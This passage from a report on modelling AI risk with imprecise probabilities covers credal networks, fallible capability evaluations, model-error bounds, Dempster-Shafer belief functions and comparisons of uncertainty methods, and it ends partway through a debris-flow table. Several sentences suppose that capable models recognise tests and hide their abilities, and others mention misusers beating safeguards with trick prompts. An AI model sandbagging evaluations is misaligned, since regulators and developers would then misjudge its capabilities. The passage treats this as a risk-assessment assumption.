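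A regulator faces this problem when a developer runs an evaluation and publishes nothing. With the original exact tables, the probability that the model has the capability is 0.77 after a flag and 0.087 without one. If the decision to publish depends only on the result, silence leaves the probability anywhere between these two figures. If flagged and unflagged results are equally likely to go unpublished, the probability returns to 0.3. De Cooman and Zaffalon point out that learning more about why results are missing can refine such a cautious conclusion but never contradict it. Here, evidence about the developer's publication policy would narrow the bounds without further tests of the model.

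### Learning from fallible evaluations

Some evidence has no effect on an interval. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) calls this belief inertia and treats it, along with dilation, as a well-known problem for sets of probabilities. In the running example, a vacuous P(C) stays vacuous after any number of fallible evaluations. With a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, each flag multiplies the odds of the capability by 8, so ten independent flags multiply them by about a billion. But the vacuous set includes a prior probability of one in a trillion, which ten flags raise only to about 0.001. For any longer series of flags, the set includes a prior small enough that the probability still ends up near zero.

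Excluding the extremes makes a large difference. If P(C) starts between 0.01 and 0.99, three flags raise the lower probability to 0.84. This requires the flags to be independent given the capability, and repeated runs of one evaluation may share the same errors.

A theorem that Piatti and colleagues proved for the imprecise Dirichlet model gives the corresponding result for the share of capable models in a population. It also holds for any other *near-ignorance* set of priors, meaning a set that is vacuous about the next case but not about every question. The theorem requires only that the observed results be possible whatever the true share, including 0 and 1. An evaluation that can produce both false positives and false negatives meets this condition.

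For the imprecise Dirichlet model, the theorem also shows which results would narrow the bounds. The lower probability that the next model is capable rises above 0 only after a result that no incapable model could produce. A working exploit written during a test might be such a result, since a model that cannot write exploits will not produce one. The upper probability falls below 1 only after a result that no capable model could produce. A failure to write an exploit does not meet this condition, because a capable model can fail or hold back.

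Piatti and colleagues show that predicting flags instead of capabilities does not avoid the problem. Their first attempt restricts the flag rate to the values that the error rates allow, here 0.1 to 0.8, and the probability of a flag on the next model then stays at 0.1 to 0.8 however many models are evaluated. Their second attempt ignores this restriction until the end, which can produce impossible answers. If the evaluation flags 5% of models, for example, the implied share of capable models is (0.05 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or about −7%. The third option, which analysts usually choose, is to treat every flag as correct. Piatti and colleagues admit that this has given useful results in practice, but they do not explain the conflict with their theorem.

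The remaining option is to exclude the most extreme priors, which made learning possible in their preliminary experiments but needs a justification. For AI evaluations, the analyst might find one in evidence from outside the tests. If at least one released model is known to have helped with a serious attack, there is little reason to keep a prior in the set under which such models are practically non-existent.

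The theorem assumes that the evaluation's error rates are known exactly. If they are uncertain, more evaluations may not help even after the extreme priors have gone. Suppose a laboratory evaluates a huge number of models and flags 31% of them. Let d be the detection rate, a the false-alarm rate and s the share of models with the capability. Then 0.31 = ds + a(1 − s), and so

s = (0.31 − a) / (d − a)

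With d between 0.6 and 0.9 and a between 0.05 and 0.2, the share of capable models can be anything from 0.16 to 0.47. Another million evaluations would measure the 31% more precisely but would leave this range almost unchanged. If capable models might hide their abilities well enough to lower the detection rate d to 0.31, the upper end rises to 1, because all the models could then be capable.

To narrow the range, the laboratory needs evidence about the error rates. It could run the evaluation on models whose capability it knows, for example because it trained them to have it. This measurement may still overstate the detection rate for other models, especially if they have learned to recognise tests and the models it trained have not.

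### Errors in the graph

The intervals so far describe doubt about the numbers in a graph that the analyst takes to be correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that any calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

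Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed, then the overall probability of a catastrophe is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

The original four-variable network gave a risk of 0.0074. If there is a 5% chance that the network is wrong, and the analyst knows nothing about the risk in that case, the lower bound is 0.95 × 0.0074 = 0.007 and the upper bound is 0.007 + 0.05 = 0.057. This is the contamination formula applied to a whole model instead of one parameter. The upper bound stays below twice the original estimate only if the chance that the network is wrong is less than about 0.75%. With the interval inputs, a 5% chance that the network is wrong widens the range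 from 0.000145–0.094 to about 0.00014–0.14.

Ord and colleagues collect some evidence on how often careful work goes wrong, which helps in judging whether 5% is too pessimistic. By one statistical estimate, 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted under close scrutiny, and many flawed papers never face retraction. Hospital staff make dose errors in 1% to 2% of drug administrations, despite the stakes. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of their statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. These figures make an error rate far below 0.1% hard to believe for risk models, although none of them measures that rate.

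Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test illustrates a model error. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. In a risk graph, the equivalent would be a missing route to harm. Widening the intervals on the existing nodes would not account for it.

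A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven shows how errors can accumulate. It put the yearly probability of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth's survival so far, and nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk.

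A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible in general, but point out that if the calculated risk is tiny, almost any other value is higher. The possibility matters more for larger estimates, so if a network gives a 40% risk, doubt about its graph should widen the range in both directions.

A second, independent argument can reduce the part of the risk about which nothing is known. Suppose two networks both give a risk of 0.0074 and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, and the upper bound falls from 0.057 to 0.0099. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used this strategy. It argued that any black holes would decay, and that any that did not would probably be unable to lose their electric charge. It also argued that even stable, neutral black holes would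 either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers still see.

Two AI risk models are unlikely to be so independent. Their builders read the same threat reports and often consult the same experts, so both teams may overlook the same route to harm. Overlooked routes are also a bigger worry for AI than for a nuclear plant. Jackson and colleagues observe in their account of the workshop that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify in advance how a system may fail, and that this assumption is a poor fit for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings.

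The analyst may be able to defend an upper limit on the risk in the case where the network is wrong, perhaps from the record of comparable technologies. A limit of 10% would lower the upper bound in the example from 0.057 to 0.012. Defending such a limit may be easier than bringing the chance of a flaw close to zero.

### Data on the right node

The amount by which new data narrows a bound depends on which network input it informs. The table shows how the bound in the running example changes when one input is fixed at its value in the original network and the others keep their ranges.

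| Input that becomes exact | Bounds on serious harm | Upper bound divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000145 to 0.094 | 648 |
| B, at 0.2 | 0.00058 to 0.038 | 65 |
| H if C and B are true, at 0.1 | 0.00055 to 0.034 | 62 |
| C, at 0.3 | 0.00034 to 0.052 | 155 |
| H if only B is true, at 0.01 | 0.00055 to 0.092 | 167 |
| Either row of E | 0.000145 to 0.094 | 648 |

Knowing either B or the harm a capable model does after a breach exactly reduces the ratio about tenfold. Learning how much harm a misuser does without the capability raises the lower bound almost fourfold but hardly affects the upper one, so it would do little for a regulator worried about the worst case. Better error rates for the evaluation don't change these bounds, although they would narrow the probability of harm after a flag. Which input is worth paying to study also depends on the decision being made.

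### Qualitative judgements

Experts who cannot defend a number may still be sure that one probability is higher than another. In the dilation example, the flag rates for capable and incapable models overlapped. Adding the judgement that a flag is at least as likely for a capable model as for an incapable one removes the dilation. The probability of the capability then runs from 0.30 to 0.89 after a flag, instead of 0.18 to 0.89, and from 0.04 to 0.30 without a flag, instead of 0.04 to 0.36. But the judgement would be false if capable models recognised the test and hid their ability, so the analyst needs a reason to believe it.

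An ordering of probabilities helps only if it excludes the combination of values that produces a bound. In the running example, adding the judgement that harm is more likely with the capability than without it changes nothing, because the two ranges (0.02 to 0.3 and 0.001 to 0.02) already guarantee this. A limit on the ratio between the two probabilities is more useful. If an expert says that the capability makes harm after a breach at most ten times as likely, this rules out the pairs 0.3 and 0.02, and 0.02 and 0.001. The bounds on harm become 0.00019 and 0.064, and the ratio between them falls from 648 to 337.

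Such judgements are most valuable for nodes with several causes, since many of their table rows describe combinations that nobody has observed. Suppose a misuser can get past the safeguards with a trick prompt, a stolen password or help from an insider. From experience with each method alone, the analyst gives success probabilities of 0.05 to 0.2, 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.01 to 0.05, respectively. She has no data on misusers who have all three. Under a *monotonicity* constraint, an extra method never lowers the chance of success, so the combination succeeds with probability at least 0.05, but the upper bound remains 1.

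A *noisy-OR* gate makes a stronger assumption, which is that each method succeeds or fails independently of the others and one success is enough. The combination then fails only if every method fails:

P(breach) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Raising any of the three probabilities raises the result, so setting all three to their lower ends gives the lower bound, 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.07, and setting them to their upper ends gives the upper bound, 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.32. The three intervals are enough to fill all eight rows of the table, and they link the rows because the success rate of a trick prompt has to be the same in each.

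The narrower range depends entirely on assuming independence. A stolen password might give access to an account with weaker filters, where trick prompts work much more often, and the true probability could then exceed 0.32. An analyst who suspects such an interaction should use the monotonicity constraint and accept the wide interval, or ask the experts about that one combination.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

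Near-ignorance priors prevent learning from fallible tests because they commit the analyst to almost nothing. A full prior distribution allows learning but requires more detail than most analysts can justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a compromise in which the analyst states one or two features of a prior, considers every prior with those features, and reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them produces.

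Typically, the assessor is confident to some degree, t, that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal g. She wants to know how confident she can be, after n tests without a failure, that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit p. The least favourable prior puts weight t exactly at the goal and the remaining weight just above the limit. Her confidence is therefore at least

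t(1 − g)ⁿ / [t(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the engineers in the running example are 80% confident, based on the design of the safeguards, that at most 1 in 10,000 attempts would succeed. Testers then make 1,000 attempts, and all of them fail. The formula gives at least 96% confidence that the success rate is below 0.002, or 1 in 500.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles by Zhao and colleagues, compares this method with an earlier analysis by the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that an autonomous car does at least as well. Zhao and colleagues reduce this to 69 million with conservative Bayesian inference.

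The saving depends on the assessor's prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The formula gives 69 million miles at 90% confidence, 273 million at 50%, which is almost the same as the classical method gives, and 477 million at 10%. With no prior confidence, no distance would be enough. Strong evidence from design and simulation therefore reduces the testing needed, but an assessor who overstates that evidence will stop testing too early.

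Conservative Bayesian inference demands much more evidence once accidents happen, because a prior that contradicts the data makes the conclusion more cautious. To show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, the classical analysis needs about 5 billion miles, during which a car exactly at that limit would cause about 43 deaths. If the car does cause 43, conservative Bayesian inference needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. The prior expressed confidence that the car almost never kills anyone, and 43 deaths are nearly impossible for such a car. Most of the remaining belief then falls on a death rate just above the limit, and shifting it takes a vast number of further miles.

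The formula also assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax this assumption by asking the assessor how confident she is that one failure makes the next more likely, or less likely. The 1,000 attempts on the safeguards may also be correlated. If the testers mostly tried variations of the same few tricks, their attempts tended to fail together, and the 96% is too high.

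## Other ways to carry ignorance through a model

An interval does not show which of its values are more likely. Analysts who have an opinion about that, or who want a narrower answer, use other methods. The choice of method can change a calculated risk by a factor of ten or more, even if the experts' statements stay the same.

### Second-order distributions

The engineers who put the probability of a breach between 0.05 and 0.5 could instead give a second-order distribution to show which values they think more likely. For example, a beta distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a strength of ten trials peaks at 0.125 and has 95% of its weight between 0.03 and 0.48.

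An analyst who assigns a probability distribution to every uncertain table entry can use Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a random value for each entry, calculates the risk in the resulting Bayesian network, and repeats this thousands of times. Instead of looking for the lowest and highest results, the analyst reads off percentiles, such as the 2.5th and 97.5th, which enclose the middle 95% of the results. Some AI risk models already use beta distributions for their inputs.

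If the computer draws the entries independently, the average risk is the same as in an ordinary Bayesian network with every entry at its mean. For example, drawing evenly from the ranges in the four-variable network gives an average probability of serious harm of 0.275 × (0.35 × 0.16 + 0.65 × 0.0105), or about 0.017. Reporting only this average would hide the spread of possible values, whose upper bound was 0.094.

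### Ten uncertain steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires ten steps, and the analyst knows only that each has a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, given the steps before it. The probability of the catastrophe is then between 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Suppose she instead draws each step's probability uniformly and independently from 0.3 to 0.9. About 95% of the results lie between 0.0005 and 0.024. The ends of this range differ by a factor of about 45, compared with 59,000 for the bounds, although she has learned nothing new about any step.

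The narrowing comes from assuming that each distribution is uniform and that the draws are independent. With independent draws, high values for some steps usually offset low values for others. The chance that all ten draws fall in the top tenth of the range is one in ten billion. Independence matters more than the uniform shape. Even if each step's probability is either 0.3 or 0.9 with equal chances, which is the most spread-out shape with the same average, about 98% of the results lie between 0.00005 and 0.039.

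Full dependence removes most of the narrowing. In this case, the computer draws one value and uses it for all ten steps.

| Method | Range of the risk | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 0.000006 to 0.35 | None |
| Sampling, a separate draw for each step | 0.0005 to 0.024 (95% of results) | 0.006 |
| Sampling, one draw for all steps | 0.00001 to 0.29 (95% of results) | 0.048 |

Dependence also raises the average eightfold, so it matters even to someone who wants only a single number. The risk exceeds 0.1 in fewer than one in a thousand independent samples, but in 18% of the fully dependent ones.

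The dependence at issue is between the analyst's errors, not between the steps. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the product already allows for one step making the next more likely. But an expert who overestimates what AI models can do will probably overestimate the probability of most of the ten steps, and one who underestimates the models will make the opposite mistake. The true degree of dependence is probably between the two sampled cases. An analyst can sample correlated values, but she then has to choose the correlation, usually without data.

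### Ignorance and variability

In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) object to treating ignorance as randomness. They would use probability theory for quantities that vary and interval analysis for quantities that are merely unknown. They think sampling from second-order distributions often requires assumptions that the analyst cannot justify.

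Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, considers two numbers, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, about which nothing else is known. Their product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Ferson put the problem to a mailing list of risk analysts, and about two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave this interval. Almost a third proposed a probabilistic method, usually sampling from uniform distributions. Sampling gives the same range but concentrates the results in the middle. Products above 0.18 make up the top seventh of the range but receive less than 3% of the probability, and nothing in the problem justifies treating them as so unlikely.

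Bayesians reply that such problems do not occur in practice. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and that experts can realistically provide more than a bare range. An engineer who gives 0.05 to 0.5 for a breach may well consider 0.1 far more likely than 0.5. An interval omits that opinion, which a well-chosen distribution would include. Intervals can also omit evidence about dependence. If ten separate experiments produced the ten estimates in the chain, their errors are probably unrelated and should partly cancel, which an upper bound of 0.35 does not take into account.

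Some data do come only as intervals, however. If a component worked at one inspection and had failed by the next, the analyst knows only that it failed in between. A laboratory can sometimes report only that a concentration is below its detection limit. Bayesians also acknowledge that choosing a distribution is difficult. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) point out that the few statements an expert makes do not determine a unique distribution. Analysts usually fit a convenient standard one, which may not match the expert's beliefs and ignores other distributions that would fit the same statements.

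Ferson argues for intervals partly because he thinks risk analysis should estimate frequencies and leave out the analyst's personal beliefs. That aim is reasonable for a study of pollution but hard to apply to an unprecedented AI catastrophe, because the endpoints of the intervals would be personal beliefs too. A better reason to use intervals here is that experts may have opinions about the endpoints but none about the shape of the distributions or the dependence between variables. If they do have opinions about shape or dependence, the analyst should use them.

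### Changing one input at a time

In one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, the analyst starts from a best estimate and moves each input through its range while the others stay fixed. The original four-variable network gave a probability of serious harm of 0.0074. Moving its inputs through the ranges used earlier gives these results:

| Input moved | Range | Resulting probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
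| B | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.0019 to 0.0185 |
| H if C and B are true | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.0026 to 0.0194 |
| C | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.0038 to 0.0128 |
| H if only B is true | 0.001 to 0.02 | 0.0061 to 0.0088 |

The method takes little computation, is easy to explain, and correctly identifies the first two inputs as the most important. But no single change raises the risk above 0.0194, while the upper bound when all the inputs can vary together is 0.094, almost five times higher, so a reader could easily mistake the largest figure in the table for a worst case.

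The gap grows with the number of inputs. If the best estimate for every step in the ten-step chain is 0.6, the risk is 0.006. Changing one step at a time moves the risk only between 0.003 and 0.009, but changing all ten together can raise it to 0.35.

One-at-a-time analysis can even miss an input's effect completely. The two radio operators from the section on computation interfere with each other if they choose the same channel. If each starts with a probability of 0.5 for channel 1, changing either probability alone leaves the chance of interference at 0.5, but changing both can move it anywhere from 0.26 to 0.82. Analysts can partly avoid the problem by varying inputs in pairs or groups, and the bounds from a credal network cover every combination.

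### Probability boxes and unknown dependence

Some quantities, such as the financial loss from an incident, are partly random and partly unknown. A *probability box*, or p-box, describes such a quantity with two curves that give the lowest and highest probability that it falls below each threshold. The box contains every distribution that stays between the curves, so it is a kind of credal set for a numerical variable.

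In another of Ferson's problems, a fixed but unknown number between 0.2 and 0.3 multiplies a random quantity with a median of 5. The logarithm of the random quantity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the unknown number is 0.2, the product is below 1 when the random quantity is below 5, which has a probability of 50%. If it is 0.3, the random quantity must be below 3.33, which has a probability of about 2%. The p-box therefore gives a probability of 2% to 50% that the product is below 1. Sampling the unknown number from a uniform distribution gives about 15%, which doesn't show that the true probability might be more than three times higher.

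P-boxes can also allow for unknown dependence between quantities. For single events, the method uses inequalities that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet published in 1935. If E has probability p and F has probability q, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(p, q)

max(p, q) ≤ P(E or F) ≤ min(1, p + q)

Two events cannot both happen more often than the rarer one does, and if their probabilities add up to more than 1, they must sometimes happen together. These limits gave the range of 0 to 0.1 for the probability that two safeguards both fail, when each fails with probability 0.1. If the failures were independent, that probability would be 0.01.

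Ferson extends the comparison to the product of two random quantities with medians of 2 and 5. If they are independent, the product exceeds 14 with a probability of 6.5%. If nothing is known about their dependence, the probability can be anything from 0 to 25%. Trying different correlations would not reveal this range, because even if the two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, the probability is only about 13%. The probability is highest when moderately high values of one quantity tend to occur with very high values of the other.

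Bounds that assume nothing about dependence are safe but can be very wide. If the ten figures of 0.3 to 0.9 were each event's probability without regard to the earlier steps, the probability that all ten happen would lie between 0 and 0.9. If they are instead each step's probability given the earlier ones, the upper bound falls to 0.35. A credal network lies between the extremes because its graph states which variables are independent and its tables describe the remaining dependence.

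### Belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory, the source of the quick but wide bounds for credal chains, measures the strength of evidence instead of the probability that something is true. Pichon (*Introduction to belief functions*, 2025) traces it to a 1967 paper by Arthur Dempster and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer. The analyst divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possible answers. The belief in a proposition is the total weight on sets that imply it. Its plausibility is the total weight on sets compatible with it, which equals one minus the belief in its opposite.

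*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends using belief and plausibility for AI catastrophes. Lohn explains these measures with a six-sided die that has only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

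Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet [C, N, I], for the certainty that the event will happen, the certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. Lohn obtains a probability from the triplet with the rule

p = C / (C + N)

Very different states of evidence can therefore lead to the same probability. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25, but the plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.25 in the first and 0.997 in the second. Different probabilities can also come from the same belief. Lohn cites work by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Both groups could have a belief of 0.0005, if the sceptical group's triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned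 group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against one and about how much they know. These triplets only illustrate what is possible, because nobody asked the groups the questions needed to work out their actual triplets.

The rule for p is the weakest part of the scheme. It ignores I, which in effect assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportion as the available evidence. For the die, giving each hidden side an even chance of a star would yield 5/12 instead of 1/3. If there is no evidence against an event, the rule gives it a probability of 1 however slight the evidence for it, as with [0.001, 0, 0.999]. If there is no evidence either way, the rule gives 0/0, which is undefined.

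Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility need not be lower and upper bounds on a probability, particularly after an analyst has combined conflicting sources. The problem can arise even with one source. In Lohn's example, Mrs. Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives a belief of 0.8 in his guilt and a plausibility of 1, since an unreliable accusation is no evidence of innocence. Lohn adds that the probability of guilt is above 80%.

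That depends on how an unreliable Mrs. Peacock would behave. Suppose there are six equally likely suspects, and that if she is unreliable, she blames Mustard whoever did it. She then accuses him with probability 1/6 + (5/6 × 0.2) = 1/3, and he is guilty in only half of those cases. The probability of guilt is 0.5, below the belief of 0.8, because the accusation itself is evidence that she is unreliable. Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, identifies the general difference, which is that a belief function does not account for the parts of the evidence for which the analyst has specified no probabilities, here the fact that Mrs. Peacock named Mustard. The same problem would arise with a forecaster who predicts an AI catastrophe whatever the evidence.

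### Combining two experts

Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. The first step is to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remaining weights of 0.85 and 0.8 represent ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The question stays open only if both experts are ignorant, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The combined belief is therefore 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, and the plausibility is 1.

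If the remaining weights, 0.85 and 0.8, represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts contradict each other. Multiplying their weights gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. *Dempster's rule* removes the conflict and rescales the other weights, so the belief in a catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. The plausibility is also 0.042 because no ignorance is left. *Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

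Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30%. She multiplies their weights by 0.3 and assigns the other 0.7 to ignorance.

| Treatment of the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
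| Certainty, with 30% trust in each expert | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty, with 30% trust in each expert | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which produces a compromise instead of adding up evidence. With 30% trust, this method gives a belief of 0.052 and a plausibility of about 0.75.

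The result of 0.042 is below both experts' figures. Bayes' rule gives this result if the probability of a catastrophe was 0.5 before either expert spoke, because 15% and 20% then both count as evidence against one. If the starting probability had been 0.01, the same figures would both have been strong evidence for a catastrophe, and combining them as independent evidence would give 0.81. The starting probability affects the result far more than the choice between the two rules does, but the triplets do not include it. A credal set that kept the experts' range would give 0.15 to 0.2 and would not treat their opinions as separate pieces of evidence.

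Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities. The report's main purpose is to make experts state the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the evidence against it. That seems useful even if the analyst then uses neither rule.

### Pearl's criticisms

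Judea Pearl, a pioneer of Bayesian networks, has argued for decades that belief functions measure an unusual quantity. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) interprets belief as the probability that the available evidence *proves* a proposition. An engineer diagnosing a circuit normally wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to rule out every other explanation. The second question makes sense in planning. For example, a teacher who will refuse to work on Tuesday evenings if there is any alternative may want to know the chance that the timetable will force her to.

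Pearl also shows that belief functions cannot express some simple kinds of ignorance. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and each has a probability of at most 1/2. Each event then needs a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/2. To get these values, each single event must have a weight of 0 and each of the three pairs a weight of 1/2, so the weights would add up to 1.5 instead of 1. The same difficulty arises for two events that each have a probability of 1/2 but whose dependence is unknown, a case that Fréchet's inequalities handle easily.

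Analysts building risk networks often know the rows of a conditional probability table but not the probability of the parent. In the four-variable network, harm after a breach had a probability of 0.1 with the dangerous capability, C, and 0.01 without it. If the probability of C is unknown, no belief function reproduces all the resulting bounds. A credal network needs only a vacuous credal set for C to do so.

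Dempster's rule can also hide missing information. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, Pearl (1999) warns that a model without an important piece of information may give equal values for belief and plausibility. Readers could then wrongly conclude that the evidence is enough to determine the probability.

A published reply, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, accepts Pearl's argument under its stated assumptions but questions whether a theory of evidence must always meet them. Pearl himself praises belief functions as a rich language for describing evidence. But when a model has to produce the probability of harm, his objections favour credal sets, which can represent all three kinds of ignorance.

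### The 2004 challenge problems

In August 2002, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, held a workshop at which specialists applied their methods to the same inputs. Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues (2004), in *Challenge problems*, set out the tasks. Most of them concern the formula

y = (a + b)ᵃ

In the first problem, a lies between 0.1 and 1 and b lies between 0 and 1. Later problems add several sources, which may agree or conflict, for each number, or replace the interval for b with a probability distribution whose parameters are uncertain.

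Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues compared the answers in *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop*. For the first problem, almost everyone found that y lies between 0.692 and 2. Two papers gave a lower bound of 0.79 because they used only the corners of the ranges. The lowest value occurs at b = 0 and a = 0.37, inside the range for a. The theorem about the corners of credal networks does not cover this formula, because y does not change linearly with a. Simple interval arithmetic gives a lower bound that is too low, 0.1, because it treats the two appearances of a as unrelated numbers.

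The methods also gave very similar bounds on the whole distribution of y in the harder problems, but their results for its average were much less similar. The table compares three teams: Kozine and Utkin, who used imprecise probabilities and weighted the sources by credibility; De Cooman and Troffaes, who used Walley's theory; and Ferson and Hajagos, who used p-boxes.

| Information given | Kozine and Utkin | De Cooman and Troffaes | Ferson and Hajagos |
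|---|---|---|---|
| One interval each for a and b | 0.69 to 2.0 | 0.69 to 2.0 | 0.69 to 2.0 |
| Several overlapping intervals for each | 0.96 to 1.42 | 1.05 to 1.12 | 0.82 to 1.44 |
| Several conflicting intervals for each | 1.19 to 1.24 | 0.69 to 2.0 | 0.95 to 1.25 |
| An interval for a, an uncertain distribution for b | 0.86 to 1.11 | 1.01 to 4.08 | 0.99 to 4.42 |

Much of the disagreement in the second and third rows comes from how the teams combined sources. De Cooman and Troffaes kept only the values all sources allowed, which gives a very narrow answer if the intervals overlap. If no value satisfied every source, they used the whole range the sources covered and got the same answer as in the first problem. Ferson and Hajagos averaged the sources instead.

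The last row is more troubling because it involves no conflicting sources. A fourth team, Helton and colleagues, obtained 1 to 3.7. Ferson and colleagues could not fully explain the differences, but suggested causes such as numerical error, different definitions of independence, and cutting off the tails of the distribution. The upper bound is easy to check by hand. The problem allows a to be 1 and the logarithm of b to have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives y an average of 1 + e^1.125, or 4.08. Upper bounds of 1.11 and 3.7 are therefore too low for the problem as stated, even though specialists calculated them for a formula with only two unknowns. Analysts should test any published bound against a few extreme cases.

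Two contributors objected to the problems and declined to solve them. Roger Cooke called them "bizarre", and Ben-Haim argued that analysts cannot usefully separate a model of uncertainty from the decision it is meant to inform. O'Hagan and Oakley also thought the problems unrealistic, but answered one after adding information of their own. Ferson and colleagues concede that the consensus may have looked stronger than it was because participants chose whether to attend. The workshop left out unknown dependence and doubt about the model itself, which are among the main difficulties in modelling AI risk.

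The methods differ most in what they require the analyst to assume:

| Method | What the analyst supplies or assumes | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order distributions with sampling | A distribution for every uncertain entry, and how the entries vary together | Percentiles and an average for the risk |
| One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis | A best estimate and a range for each input, with only one input wrong at a time | The effect of each input near the best estimate |
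| Probability boxes | Bounds on each quantity's distribution, with or without an assumption about dependence | Bounds on the probability of crossing any threshold |
| Fréchet bounds | The probability of each event, with no assumption about dependence | Bounds on the probability that all, or any, of the events happen |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | Weights on sets of answers, usually independent sources, and a rule for conflict | Belief and plausibility, which may not bound a probability |
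| Credal network | A graph with its independences, and a credal set for each table row | Lower and upper probabilities for any event in the network |

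## Results from credal networks built for physical, military and financial risks

Researchers have built credal networks for debris flows, aircraft, nuclear plants and banks. Most of the publications give few output figures, but three of the models come with enough detail to judge whether their bounds were usable. The bounds were narrowest where measurements and physical laws already largely determined the answer.

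### Debris flows in the Swiss Alps

A debris flow is a moving mass of water and sediment, intermediate between a landslide and a flood. Antonucci and Andrea Salvetti, an expert on natural hazards, worked on a credal network that predicts where debris flows will start in the Swiss canton of Ticino. Its 23 variables include rock type, rain intensity and the thickness of debris that the water could carry away. A thickness of more than 50 centimetres counts as a high hazard.

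Only ten of the variables have intervals. For six of them, including geology, land use and slope, the intervals come from a geographical database through the imprecise Dirichlet model. The expert supplied the intervals for the other four, which include channel width and grain size. Formulas determine the remaining variables by calculating runoff from rainfall, water depth from runoff, and unstable debris from water depth.

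Antonucci tested the network on six areas where debris flows had already happened. The inputs were each area's terrain and the heaviest rain expected there once in ten years. The network gave these probabilities for the thickness of movable debris:

| Area | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.048 | 0.941 |
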